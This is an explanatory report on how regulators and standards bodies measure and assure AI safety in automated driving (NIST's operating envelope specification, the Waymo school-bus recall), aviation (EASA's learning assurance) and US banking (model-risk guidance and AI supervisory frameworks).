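Two companies can both exclude driving in "heavy rain" and mean different things, and a regulator can't check a limit that has no number. NIST began working on this problem after a 2019 workshop with the Department of Transportation, which *Workshop Report* (Greer, Griffor and Wollman, 2019) describes. Two years later, *Automated Driving System Safety Measurement Part 1* (Griffor, Wollman and Greer, 2021) proposed the operating envelope specification (OES), a structured description of the driving environment that supports calculations about how a vehicle will perform in it.

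A NIST blog post compares the domain to the vehicle's résumé and the specification to a job description. The domain lists what the vehicle can supposedly handle. The specification adds measurements of the surroundings, the behaviours the job requires (such as changing lanes) and criteria for judging those behaviours. In one example from NIST (2023), a car keeping to its lane should stay within six inches of the centre line.

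A simplified calculation shows what numbers add. A car travelling at speed *v* that takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

Suppose the software reacts in half a second, wet tyres allow braking at 4 metres per second squared, and in heavy rain the sensors reliably detect a pedestrian in dark clothes only 40 metres away. The highest safe speed is then 16 metres per second, or about 36 mph. At 45 mph the car would need about 61 metres to stop on the same road. This calculation supports the 35 mph limit in the hypothetical domain, and an inspector can challenge the limit by measuring the grip or the sensor range.

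NIST has kept developing the idea. It funded Virginia Tech's *Quantifying the Operating Conditions of ADS-Equipped Vehicles Using ODD Elements*, and in a 2024 report it applied the specification to automatic emergency braking. *Standards and Performance Metrics for On‐Road Automated Vehicles* (Schlenoff, Kootbally and colleagues, 2024) reports that NIST's September 2023 workshop drew more than 600 people.

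The newest project moves from the surroundings to the vehicle's decisions. NIST's *Measurement Science for Automated Vehicles* describes a simulator that any company's driving software can plug into without revealing its code. NIST is building the scenarios with the Department of Transportation and NHTSA, partly from NHTSA's crash data, and plans four tiers of measurement:

1. Track warning signs during each scenario. One is time to collision, the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed.
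2. Predict what is likely to happen next.
3. Compare the vehicle's action with the best one available, worked out by simulating the alternatives.
4. Look for patterns of mistakes across many scenarios.

The third tier matters because a bad decision often does no harm. A car that drives past a stopped school bus when no child is near will not crash and will score well on time to collision. Comparing that decision with the right one, to wait, would reveal the mistake if NIST's definition of "best" includes traffic law.

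No regulator appears to have adopted the operating envelope specification. Transport officials have taken part in NIST's working group, and NIST staff have visited NHTSA's test centre in Ohio to discuss working together. But NHTSA (2026) did not mention the specification when it described its research to Congress in March, though it listed its own work on choosing test scenarios that reflect a system's operational boundaries. In the new project, NIST again leaves regulators and industry to set acceptable performance thresholds.

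### How many miles would be enough

An obvious alternative to all this is to let the cars drive and count the deaths. The trouble is that deaths are rare. If a fleet causes them at a rate of *r* per mile, and they occur independently, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than *r*, the company needs a distance over which a fleet with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

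e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got about 275 million miles. If 2,500 cars, Zoox's limit for one year, each drove 150 miles a day, they would take two years to cover that distance, the full length of the exemption.

That figure assumes no deaths. A single death raises it to about 435 million miles. Meeting the requirement would show only that the fleet is probably no worse than the average driver, a group that includes people who are drunk, asleep or texting. The calculation also assumes that driving conditions and software stay the same. Miles driven on dry streets in Phoenix are weak evidence of safety in Boston sleet, and if the company updates its software in the second year, a good record may describe a version it no longer uses.

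### The record so far

Injuries and airbag deployments are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can produce useful evidence about them sooner. Most of that evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a comparison with human drivers, covering 56.7 million driverless miles through that January. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires and the mileage from the company. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes from the same places and types of road, and adjusted for injuries not reported to the police.

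Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, with a 95% interval from 87% to 99%. Injury crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists were also significantly less common, and none of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common. Waymo later said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, in a statement quoted by Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than for human-driven cars.

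The comparison has weaknesses. Waymo supplied the mileage and employs the researchers. The adjustment for unreported injuries raises the estimated rate of injury crashes for human drivers. Some adjustment is clearly right, but its size is an estimate. Robotaxis often travel empty, so some crashes that would have hurt a human driver hurt nobody, though this can't explain the result for pedestrians, who are outside the car. None of these weaknesses seems large enough to turn a reduction of 80% or 90% into an increase.

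Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, raises a more serious objection, that Waymo has driven too few miles to show whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers nationally would have about a 54% chance of covering 56.7 million miles without killing anyone. Waymo's fleet has grown since, but each city and motorway it adds also changes the domain. Waymo's figures are not evidence about Tesla or Zoox, which use different vehicles and software.

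### The school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and drivers generally have to stop and wait. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta did not stay stopped. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. By 20 November the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases since the start of the school year. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that in one of them a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

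These illegal passes of school buses were not collisions, so crash rates don't include them. The cars were also within their operating domain, since school buses are an ordinary part of weekday morning traffic in a city. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said it had found a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. A test that ended once the car had stopped would have missed this fault. How Waymo tested the behaviour is not public, but its testing did not prevent the illegal passes.

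Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district counted five more violations after that letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. On 20 November it asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, as Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports. This request would narrow the cars' operating domain by adding a time limit, which it had not had before. Four days later Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked Waymo in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had complied or planned to.

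Waymo refused, arguing that its latest update already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. If so, a suspension would have moved some of its passengers into cars whose drivers were more likely to pass a bus. The argument was reasonable, but it depended on the fix working, and at that point the evidence for the fix came from Waymo itself.

On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The vehicles had already received the new software between 5 and 17 November, without going back to a garage, as The Washington Times (2025) reports. The faulty versions began with the release of 20 August, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations in a period starting in May, so it would be useful to know whether any came before that release.

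Waymo tested its cars with the district's buses in December, but the violations continued, and the Austin total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't enforce its recommendations, opened its own inquiry on 23 January, Education Week (2026) reports.

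Austin's violation counts don't show whether the update worked. There were 19 violations in roughly the first 13 weeks of school, or about 1.5 a week, and then five in the next five or so weeks of term. At the earlier rate there would have been about seven in the second period, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time. A better measure would divide the violations by the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped bus, which the company is best placed to count.

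The zero-failure formula applies to failures at stopped buses as well as to deaths. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails at fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure. Fifty runs without a failure in a car park would rule out only failure rates above about 6%. Simulation can supply thousands of encounters, but someone then has to check that the simulated buses behave like real ones.

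### Safety cases

A safety case is supposed to connect the evidence to each part of the domain, which neither a mileage total nor a list of passed tests does. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller ones until a test, an analysis or a record can support each of them. Britain has long required safety cases for hazardous work such as offshore drilling. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an automated vehicle should cover.

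For the hypothetical taxi service, the claim might be that the car responds safely to any stopped school bus in its domain. Part of the case could run as follows:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The software recognises a bus that is loading children | Recorded and staged encounters from every lane, in daylight, darkness and rain | A design of bus that the tests left out |
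| The car stops and stays stopped until the signals end | Track tests that run through the whole loading cycle | Tests that end when the car stops |
| Remote staff never send the car past the bus | Drills and recordings of real sessions | Staff who can't see the stop arm on their screens |
| The company hears of any violation within a day | An agreement to share footage from cameras on the buses | A school district without cameras |

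The last column is the most useful because the author has to look for the gap before a bus driver encounters it, and a reviewer has specific points to challenge. The table also shows what to do when evidence is missing. The University of York advises that a developer who can't demonstrate enough safety within the defined conditions may need to restrict them further. If the track tests had not covered the full loading cycle, the service could stay off the roads at school times until they did. Austin's schools asked for the same restriction, but only after 19 violations, and they needed the company to agree to it.

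A safety case depends on the honesty of the people who write it, and a developer has good reason to make it persuasive. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry into the loss of a British military Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people preparing it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A robotaxi company with tens of millions of safe miles could easily make the same assumption. An independent reviewer helps, particularly one who can refuse a permit, and California's DMV proposed in 2025 to ask permit applicants for safety cases. The reviewer would still have to decide how often cars can illegally pass stopped buses before the risk is unacceptable. If a fleet meets 100,000 stopped buses a year, a failure rate of one in 1,000 means that its cars illegally pass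 about 100 of them.

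## Aviation: tying training data to flight conditions

Aviation regulators ask for stronger evidence before a system enters service because an aircraft has to keep flying in conditions, such as fog, where a driverless taxi could usually pull over. How much evidence they ask for depends on how bad a failure would be. Makers of ordinary software supply this evidence by writing down what the software must do and linking each piece of code to one of those requirements. This doesn't work for a neural network, which learns its behaviour from examples, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to show instead that the examples cover the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

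### Assurance levels

Engineers begin by asking what would happen if each function of a system failed. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be and the more work they must do to keep errors out of the design. European and US guidance for large aircraft uses roughly these figures:

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Highest probability per flight hour | Objectives for software |
|---|---|---|---|
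| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | A | 1 in a billion | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | B | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | C | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | D | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| No effect on safety | E | No limit | 0 |

The last column comes from DO-178C, the industry's software standard. One typical objective is that tests cover every requirement.

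The figure of one in a billion comes from old accident records. Large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which allows each one per billion hours. Aviation has an explicit pass mark set by regulators, which none of the fields discussed so far has.

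Flight testing can't verify that mark. The zero-failure formula used for robotaxis would require about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, which would take 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. For conventional software, regulators don't ask for a measured failure rate. EASA explains that safety assessments treat only hardware failures as random and rely on disciplined development to make software errors unlikely.

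The system works only if someone judges the severity correctly. Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS, a flight control function on the 737 MAX, as "major" in normal flight because it assumed pilots would react quickly. In 2018 and 2019, MCAS responded to faulty sensor readings in two crashes that killed 346 people.

### What tracing the code misses

Suppose an aircraft's software is required to sound a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A reviewer can find the code that does this and the tests that check it, and can also ask why any other code is there. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes this traceability as part of the foundation of software certification. At Level A, the tests must also exercise every decision in the code.

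A network that finds a runway in a camera image has a requirement too, but no particular lines of code implement it. The same short program multiplies and adds numbers for every image, so testing one photograph can run nearly all of the code yet reveal almost nothing about the millions of learned numbers that determine the answer. "Find the runway" is also hard to break into smaller requirements, because nobody can write down how every runway looks in every light. EASA (2026) made a similar point to Asia-Pacific regulators in September, adding that a model's behaviour can't be separated from its data and training.

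### EASA's method

EASA set out its approach, which it calls "learning assurance", in a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper's examples include a visual landing guidance system that EASA studied with the Swiss company Daedalean. A simpler hypothetical system, a camera that helps the pilot of a small aircraft line up with the runway, can show how the steps fit together.

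The developer first defines two domains. The operational domain covers the whole system and might include paved runways, daylight and a range of approach angles. The operational design domain (ODD) covers only the learned component, but in more detail, adding conditions that affect the camera such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The ODD can be narrower than the operational domain. If the learned component is unreliable in rain, for example, the developer can leave rain out of the ODD, but another part of the system then has to handle rain.

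Next, the developer has to show that the data cover the ODD. One way is to divide the range of each condition into bands, treat each combination of bands as a box, and count the images in each box. With five conditions and ten bands for each, there are 100,000 boxes, and a million images would average ten per box. With eight conditions, the same million images would leave at least 99% of the 100 million boxes empty. Developers therefore can't show coverage by counting alone, and EASA accepts that doing so usually takes extensive expert judgement.

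The images should cover the range of flight conditions, and their mix should also match real flights. Statistical tests can compare the spread of altitudes or times of day, but EASA notes that nobody can list every possible background in an image. Test images must be separate from training images and should ideally be real, with synthetic images filling gaps such as situations too dangerous to fly.

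The third step is to bound the generalisation gap, the difference between the network's error rate on its training data and the rate to expect in service. One bound from statistical learning theory is

gap < √( (d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

where *n* is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and *d* measures how complicated a pattern the type of network can fit. With a million images, a *d* of 10,000 and a δ of 5%, the gap could be as large as 23 percentage points. A large network can have a *d* greater than the number of images, which makes the bound useless. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data.

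The alternative is a large independent test set. With *m* test images, a standard bound on how far the true error rate can exceed the measured one is √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ), or about 0.4 points for 100,000 images. This bound requires the images to be independent. If they are 1,000 video frames from each of 100 approaches, a network that misreads one runway will probably misread it in frame after frame. In the worst case, the test is only as informative as 100 independent images, and the margin is 12 points. NIST's statistics for language models lead to the same conclusion, that repeating old questions gives little information about performance on new ones.

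Even a tight bound on the error rate applies only to the average. If the sun is low behind the runway on three approaches in 1,000, a network that fails on all of those approaches and no others has an error rate of just 0.3%. EASA therefore wants developers to look for parts of the ODD where errors cluster, then fix the errors or restrict the system's use.

The system also needs to recognise inputs from outside the ODD. It's easy to check whether the altitude is in range, but detecting an image unlike the training images is much harder and may take a second model. EASA expects the aircraft to remain safe in either case, with alerts and procedures for when the system can't perform its function.

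The rate of undetected errors depends heavily on the rest of the aircraft, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one approach in 1,000 falls outside the ODD, the network misplaces the runway on half of these, and the detector misses one in 100 of those errors. That leaves five undetected errors per million approaches. A cross-check against satellite navigation that missed one error in 1,000 would cut this to five per billion, if its failures were unrelated to the camera's. A second camera network trained on the same images might misplace the same runways and catch almost none of the errors. EASA tells developers to check that the errors of supposedly independent parts are uncorrelated.

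Developers often simplify a trained network so that it can run on an aircraft's computer, and they must then test the simplified version again. Once the network is in service, they must record data and set thresholds to check whether their assumptions about the operational design domain (ODD) still hold. If the data show an unsafe condition, EASA can issue an airworthiness directive requiring operators to act.

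EASA leaves the choice of tools and processes to developers, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out. This makes sense while the methods are changing, but an applicant can't be sure in advance how much evidence will be enough.

### A collision avoidance network

Collision avoidance is an easier case than landing by camera because the inputs are a few numbers. ACAS Xu, a system for uncrewed aircraft, uses a precalculated table to determine whether to turn away from another aircraft. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers. In 2016 Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space. The networks did at least as well as the table in simulated encounters.

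A later version used 45 small networks, one for each combination of five possible previous instructions and nine values for the time until the two aircraft would reach the same height. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and took five inputs: the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The network then chose among no turn, a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn.

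Here the developer can generate training data for any part of the domain, because the table supplies the right answer. EASA makes an exception for networks like this one, which stand in for an existing model, and allows all the test data to come from that model. The network may still behave oddly between tested points.

In 2017 Katz and colleagues addressed this with Reluplex, a program that can prove how a neural network behaves for every input within a given range. They proved, for instance, that the networks they checked would never advise "no turn" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, within set limits of distance and speed. They also found an input for which one network broke a different rule, and some other checks ran out of time.

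A proof of this kind covers more situations than any flight test could, but it needs a rule that can be stated mathematically. "The other aircraft is ahead" can be defined as a range of angles, but there is no such definition for "There is a runway in the picture". The networks that process images are also far larger, which makes them harder to verify. EASA considers these formal methods promising, but so far limited to checking small regions around particular inputs.

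### Europe, the United States and the joint standard

EASA is turning its guidance into rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and took comments until 10 March 2026. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, as of September EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published a second proposal, which will apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. In June the agency also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper. EASA (2026) extended the paper to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with a remote human or none.

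The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has published much less detail. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles, such as working within existing aviation processes and starting with lower-risk uses. It gives no dates, whereas EASA expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050 in its roadmap (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). The FAA calls its roadmap a living document but does not appear to have released a second version. According to Urban Air Mobility News, the agency planned in 2024 to issue a policy statement telling applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss a route to certification early on. For now, an American applicant has to work out much of the required evidence with the FAA case by case.

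Both agencies hope to draw on a standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, that SAE International is writing with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Their joint committee, formed in 2019, includes companies, regulators and universities. In August 2025 it aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, according to the slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with publication targeted for 31 December. Supporting documents, including worked examples and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would need, are due in June 2027. People from Airbus and Thales chair the European group, so companies that will have to meet the standard are helping to write it, though the regulators still decide whether following it is enough.

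### What regulators still exclude

Under its 2024 guidance, EASA will not at first accept machine learning in components that need Level A or B assurance. A developer can't avoid this limit by assigning the network a lower level than the component that contains it. For networks trained without labelled examples, the highest level EASA will accept is Level D. EASA set these limits because it has little operational experience with machine learning and because nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the hardest objectives. It plans to revisit them as experience grows.

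EASA also excludes systems that keep learning in flight. The evidence for a network applies to one fixed set of learned numbers, so a system that changed them in flight would no longer be the one EASA had approved. Two aircraft of the same type could also come to behave differently. The FAA's roadmap similarly separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

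EASA also left generative AI that uses large language models out of its 2024 guidance, but planned to widen the scope in later issues. These models are hard to fit into the method because a developer can define a range of approach angles, but can't easily define the range of things a pilot might say.

Language models may be used sooner on the ground than in flight. Lufthansa has studied a troubleshooting assistant under a research partnership with EASA. EASA reasons that a tool may not need qualification, a formal check that it is fit for its job, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A mechanic can test a valve that the assistant identifies as faulty, but checking the assistant's output won't identify a fault it left out. The mechanic therefore still needs a diagnostic procedure that doesn't depend on the assistant.

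Some companies are avoiding the hardest questions. EASA observes that the safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards AI based on explicit rules. Kairós Aeroespacial, which makes an assistant that helps pilots compare options, stresses that the pilot still makes the decision. EASA has also been working on an AI system that detects other aircraft, and the agency's AI programme manager thought it might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. It is not clear whether that happened.

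### Why aviation wrote its own methods

NIST seems to have little direct role in this work. EASA follows the work of SC 42, the international committee to which NIST hopes to pass its draft standard on testing and evaluation, so some of NIST's ideas could reach aviation that way. But NIST is keeping that draft independent of sector. An aircraft maker needs to know how an error rate on images relates to a limit on catastrophic failures per flight hour, and a general standard doesn't include such a limit.

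Aviation also had a working system of safety assessments, and EASA wants machine learning to disturb it as little as possible. EASA requires a system that uses machine learning to be at least as safe as a conventional one. Separate rules for AI would be awkward because a neural network in a cockpit shares its sensors, power supply and displays with ordinary software, and the safety assessment has to cover them all together.

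## Banking: firms define the conditions and supervisors check them

When an American bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the bank states what the model is for, tests it and decides how much error to tolerate. Examiners then check how well the bank has done this. Bank supervisors do not publish a maximum failure rate for these models, as aviation regulators do for aircraft systems. Three federal agencies share the supervision: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

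### The 2011 approach and its replacement

The Federal Reserve and the OCC set out the approach in April 2011, in guidance that bankers call SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. The agencies warned that a model can do harm if it is wrong or if a bank uses a sound model for a job that doesn't suit it. They expected a bank to write down each model's purpose and limits, have it validated by people who did not build it, monitor it in use, and keep records that examiners could inspect.

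They also expected "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to find a fault, the independence to report it and enough standing to get it fixed. An analyst who finds a serious error but can't delay the launch does not provide effective challenge.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and most of the other ideas but loosens the terms:

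| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Validators | Some independence from the people who build and use the model | The rigour of the review matters more than where the reviewers sit in the organisation |
| A bank that falls short | Examiners could criticise it | Falling short "will not result in supervisory criticism" |
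| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Agencies can still act if poor management of a model breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. But an examiner who finds that a bank never validated its loan model must now show that one of these applies, whereas the missing validation alone used to be enough to justify criticism. On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

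The guidance still covers an ordinary machine learning model that predicts defaults, but not a chatbot or an agent. Michelle Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, explained in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its purpose and that new technology might need a different approach.

The guidance can cover one part of a system but not another. If a language model reads an applicant's payslips and passes the income figure to a conventional credit model, the guidance covers only the credit model. The credit model's validators should check the quality of its inputs, so they may well notice misread payslips, but the guidance does not call for anyone to validate the language model.

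### What examiners ask about generative AI

The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, but they do not appear to have done so by early December. On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

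The framework grades each use of AI by what could go wrong, not by how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal memos. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or money, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well anyone can explain the output, and where the system came from. The framework has four tiers, and Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 4 as tools that people control and that expose no customer data, and Tier 1 as systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or their money.

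The OCC is more sceptical of human review than the British police or the federal personnel office have been. It tells examiners to consider whether reviewers have the information, authority and time to stop a bad decision. A loan officer who approves 300 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has an average of 96 seconds for each, and an examiner could reasonably doubt that the officer is really reviewing them.

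### A car-loan model

Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets uses a machine learning model to decide on car loans. The model estimates the chance that a borrower will fall 90 days behind within two years. The bank has approved it for loans of $5,000 to $60,000 in six states, to people with at least a year of credit history. Loan officers decide all other applications. Its developers trained the model on loans made in 2021 and 2022.

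The agencies mention several kinds of test in their guidance. For this model they might work as follows:

| Test | What the validators do | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Ask why each factor should predict default | A factor that mainly stands in for race or age |
| Out-of-sample | Score loans from 2021–22 that the builders held back | A model that memorised its training loans |
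| Out-of-time | Score loans from 2023 | A model that worked only in the economy of 2021–22 |
| Benchmarking | Compare it with a simpler model | Complexity that adds nothing |
| Back-testing | Compare predictions with actual defaults once the model is in use | Estimates that are too high or too low |

In the out-of-time test, the model predicts that 4% of 5,000 borrowers will default, but 250 of them, or 5%, do. The standard error is about 0.28 percentage points, so a gap that large would very rarely occur by chance if defaults were independent. The model may still give the riskiest borrowers the worst scores, in which case the bank can adjust the estimates without rebuilding the model. The agencies let the bank decide how large a gap is acceptable.

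No test on past loans can show how the model would do with people the bank used to turn down, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. If the bank wants to approve more of them, it needs new evidence, perhaps from a small number of trial loans.

Defaults also take up to two years to appear, so the bank watches its applicants for early signs of change. Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI):

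PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of applicants in score band *i* when the bank built the model, and aᵢ is the share now. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 a large change. The agencies' guidance contains neither the index nor those figures, so the bank has to adopt them itself.

Suppose each of five bands held 20% of applicants at the start. This quarter the shares, from riskiest to safest, are 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%:

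PSI = 0.041 + 0.011 + 0 + 0.014 + 0.069 ≈ 0.135

The bank's monitoring plan requires a review when the value is above 0.1. The reviewers find that the bank has begun taking applications through used-car dealers, whose customers the model's builders never studied. The bank could send those applications to loan officers until it has tested the model on such applications.

The index would also be 0.135 if the shares were reversed and applicants had become safer. It can stay at zero while the model fails, such as when a recession makes the same kinds of applicants default more often. The bank therefore also needs back-testing, even though the results come late.

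### Reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B also require a lender that rejects an applicant to give the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. A very accurate model could still leave a bank unable to give these reasons.

American Banker's *Agencies may issue information request on AI adoption, Fed official says* reports on 2021 remarks by Lael Brainard, then a Federal Reserve governor. She said that to comply with fair-lending law, firms need to understand the basis on which a machine learning model assesses creditworthiness.

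Finding the reasons is easiest with an old-fashioned scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. Suppose the pass mark is 150 points and an applicant scores 125:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those just above the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances compared with limits | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Time since last late payment | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 45 | 30 |
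| Income compared with debts | 50 | 45 | 47 |
| Total | 125 | 185 | 152 |

Compared with all applicants, this one falls furthest behind on card balances, then on length of history. Compared with applicants who only just passed, this one falls furthest behind on the recent late payment, then on card balances. The official commentary on Regulation B allows either comparison, so the applicant could get either of two accurate letters, with different implications for what to fix before reapplying.

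The car-loan model is harder to explain because the effect of one factor can depend on the others. The bank must use an approximate method to divide the score among them, and its validators should test that method too. They could take 500 rejected applications, improve only the factors named in each letter, and count how often the model then approves the loan. If it rarely does, the letters probably omit something. A language model would be a poor substitute because it can give fluent reasons that played no part in the decision.

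### From NIST's framework to 230 control objectives

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework describes general outcomes, and each organisation works out what they mean in practice. On 19 February 2026 the Treasury released a version for finance, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, according to ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026). The Cyber Risk Institute, a nonprofit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, developed this version with more than 100 institutions and help from NIST.

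The institute kept NIST's headings and added 230 control objectives beneath them: 81 under govern, 47 under map, 59 under measure and 43 under manage. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), by a firm that contributed to the framework and sells advice on using it, traces one NIST outcome to a matching objective, GV-1.1.1. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) summarises another from the same group. Applied to the car loans, they look like this:

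| Step | What it asks for | What the bank might do |
|---|---|---|
| NIST outcome, Govern 1.1 | Understand, manage and document the legal requirements that involve AI | Record that Regulation B applies to the model |
| Objective 1.1.1 | Build laws, contracts and sector requirements into policies and operations, and keep verifying compliance as they change | Require reasons in every rejection letter and make someone responsible for tracking the rule |
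| Objective 1.1.3 | Have procedures, including audits and impact assessments, to check that AI systems comply with the law | Have auditors compare a sample of letters with the model's scores |

The institute turned a description of a well-run organisation into tasks that someone can carry out and an auditor can check. It also added contracts, which matter when a supplier owns the model. A companion guide gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence for each objective. But Objective 1.1.1 doesn't specify a law or a pass mark, so the bank still has to decide how many letters to check and how many wrong reasons it will tolerate.

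Each bank classifies its own use of AI, and that classification determines how much of the framework applies. At the first of four stages, 21 objectives apply, and all 230 apply to a bank that has built AI into its whole business. FTI Consulting's *Banking’s AI Rulebook* points out that the classification can be subjective. A bank that gives its staff ChatGPT might call this "minimal" use, with 126 objectives, or "evolving" use, with 193. If one employee pastes in customer data, the lower classification may leave out controls that the bank needs.

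The framework is voluntary, but state examiners may soon ask about the same things. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors drew on it and on NIST's original framework for an examination guide released in September, according to the National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* (2026). Each state decides whether to use the guide. Alabama will do so from 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations* (2026).

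### How much to leave to the banks

Banks use models for jobs as different as pricing bonds and spotting stolen cards, so a single standard would be hard to write. The same model can also carry different risks at different banks. A bank that lends across six states can absorb a factory closure that would ruin a bank in the factory's town, so the local bank may need a stricter trigger for model review. Bowman (2026) argued in *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion* that banks know their customers, communities and appetite for risk better than the Federal Reserve does.

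Detailed rules for AI agents could be out of date within months, and the agencies took 15 years to revise their guidance on models. The American Bankers Association says banks already work under extensive rules on matters such as fair lending and cybersecurity, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025). The FDIC has asked for comments on how its technology examiners can tell unsafe adoption from a properly controlled experiment, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

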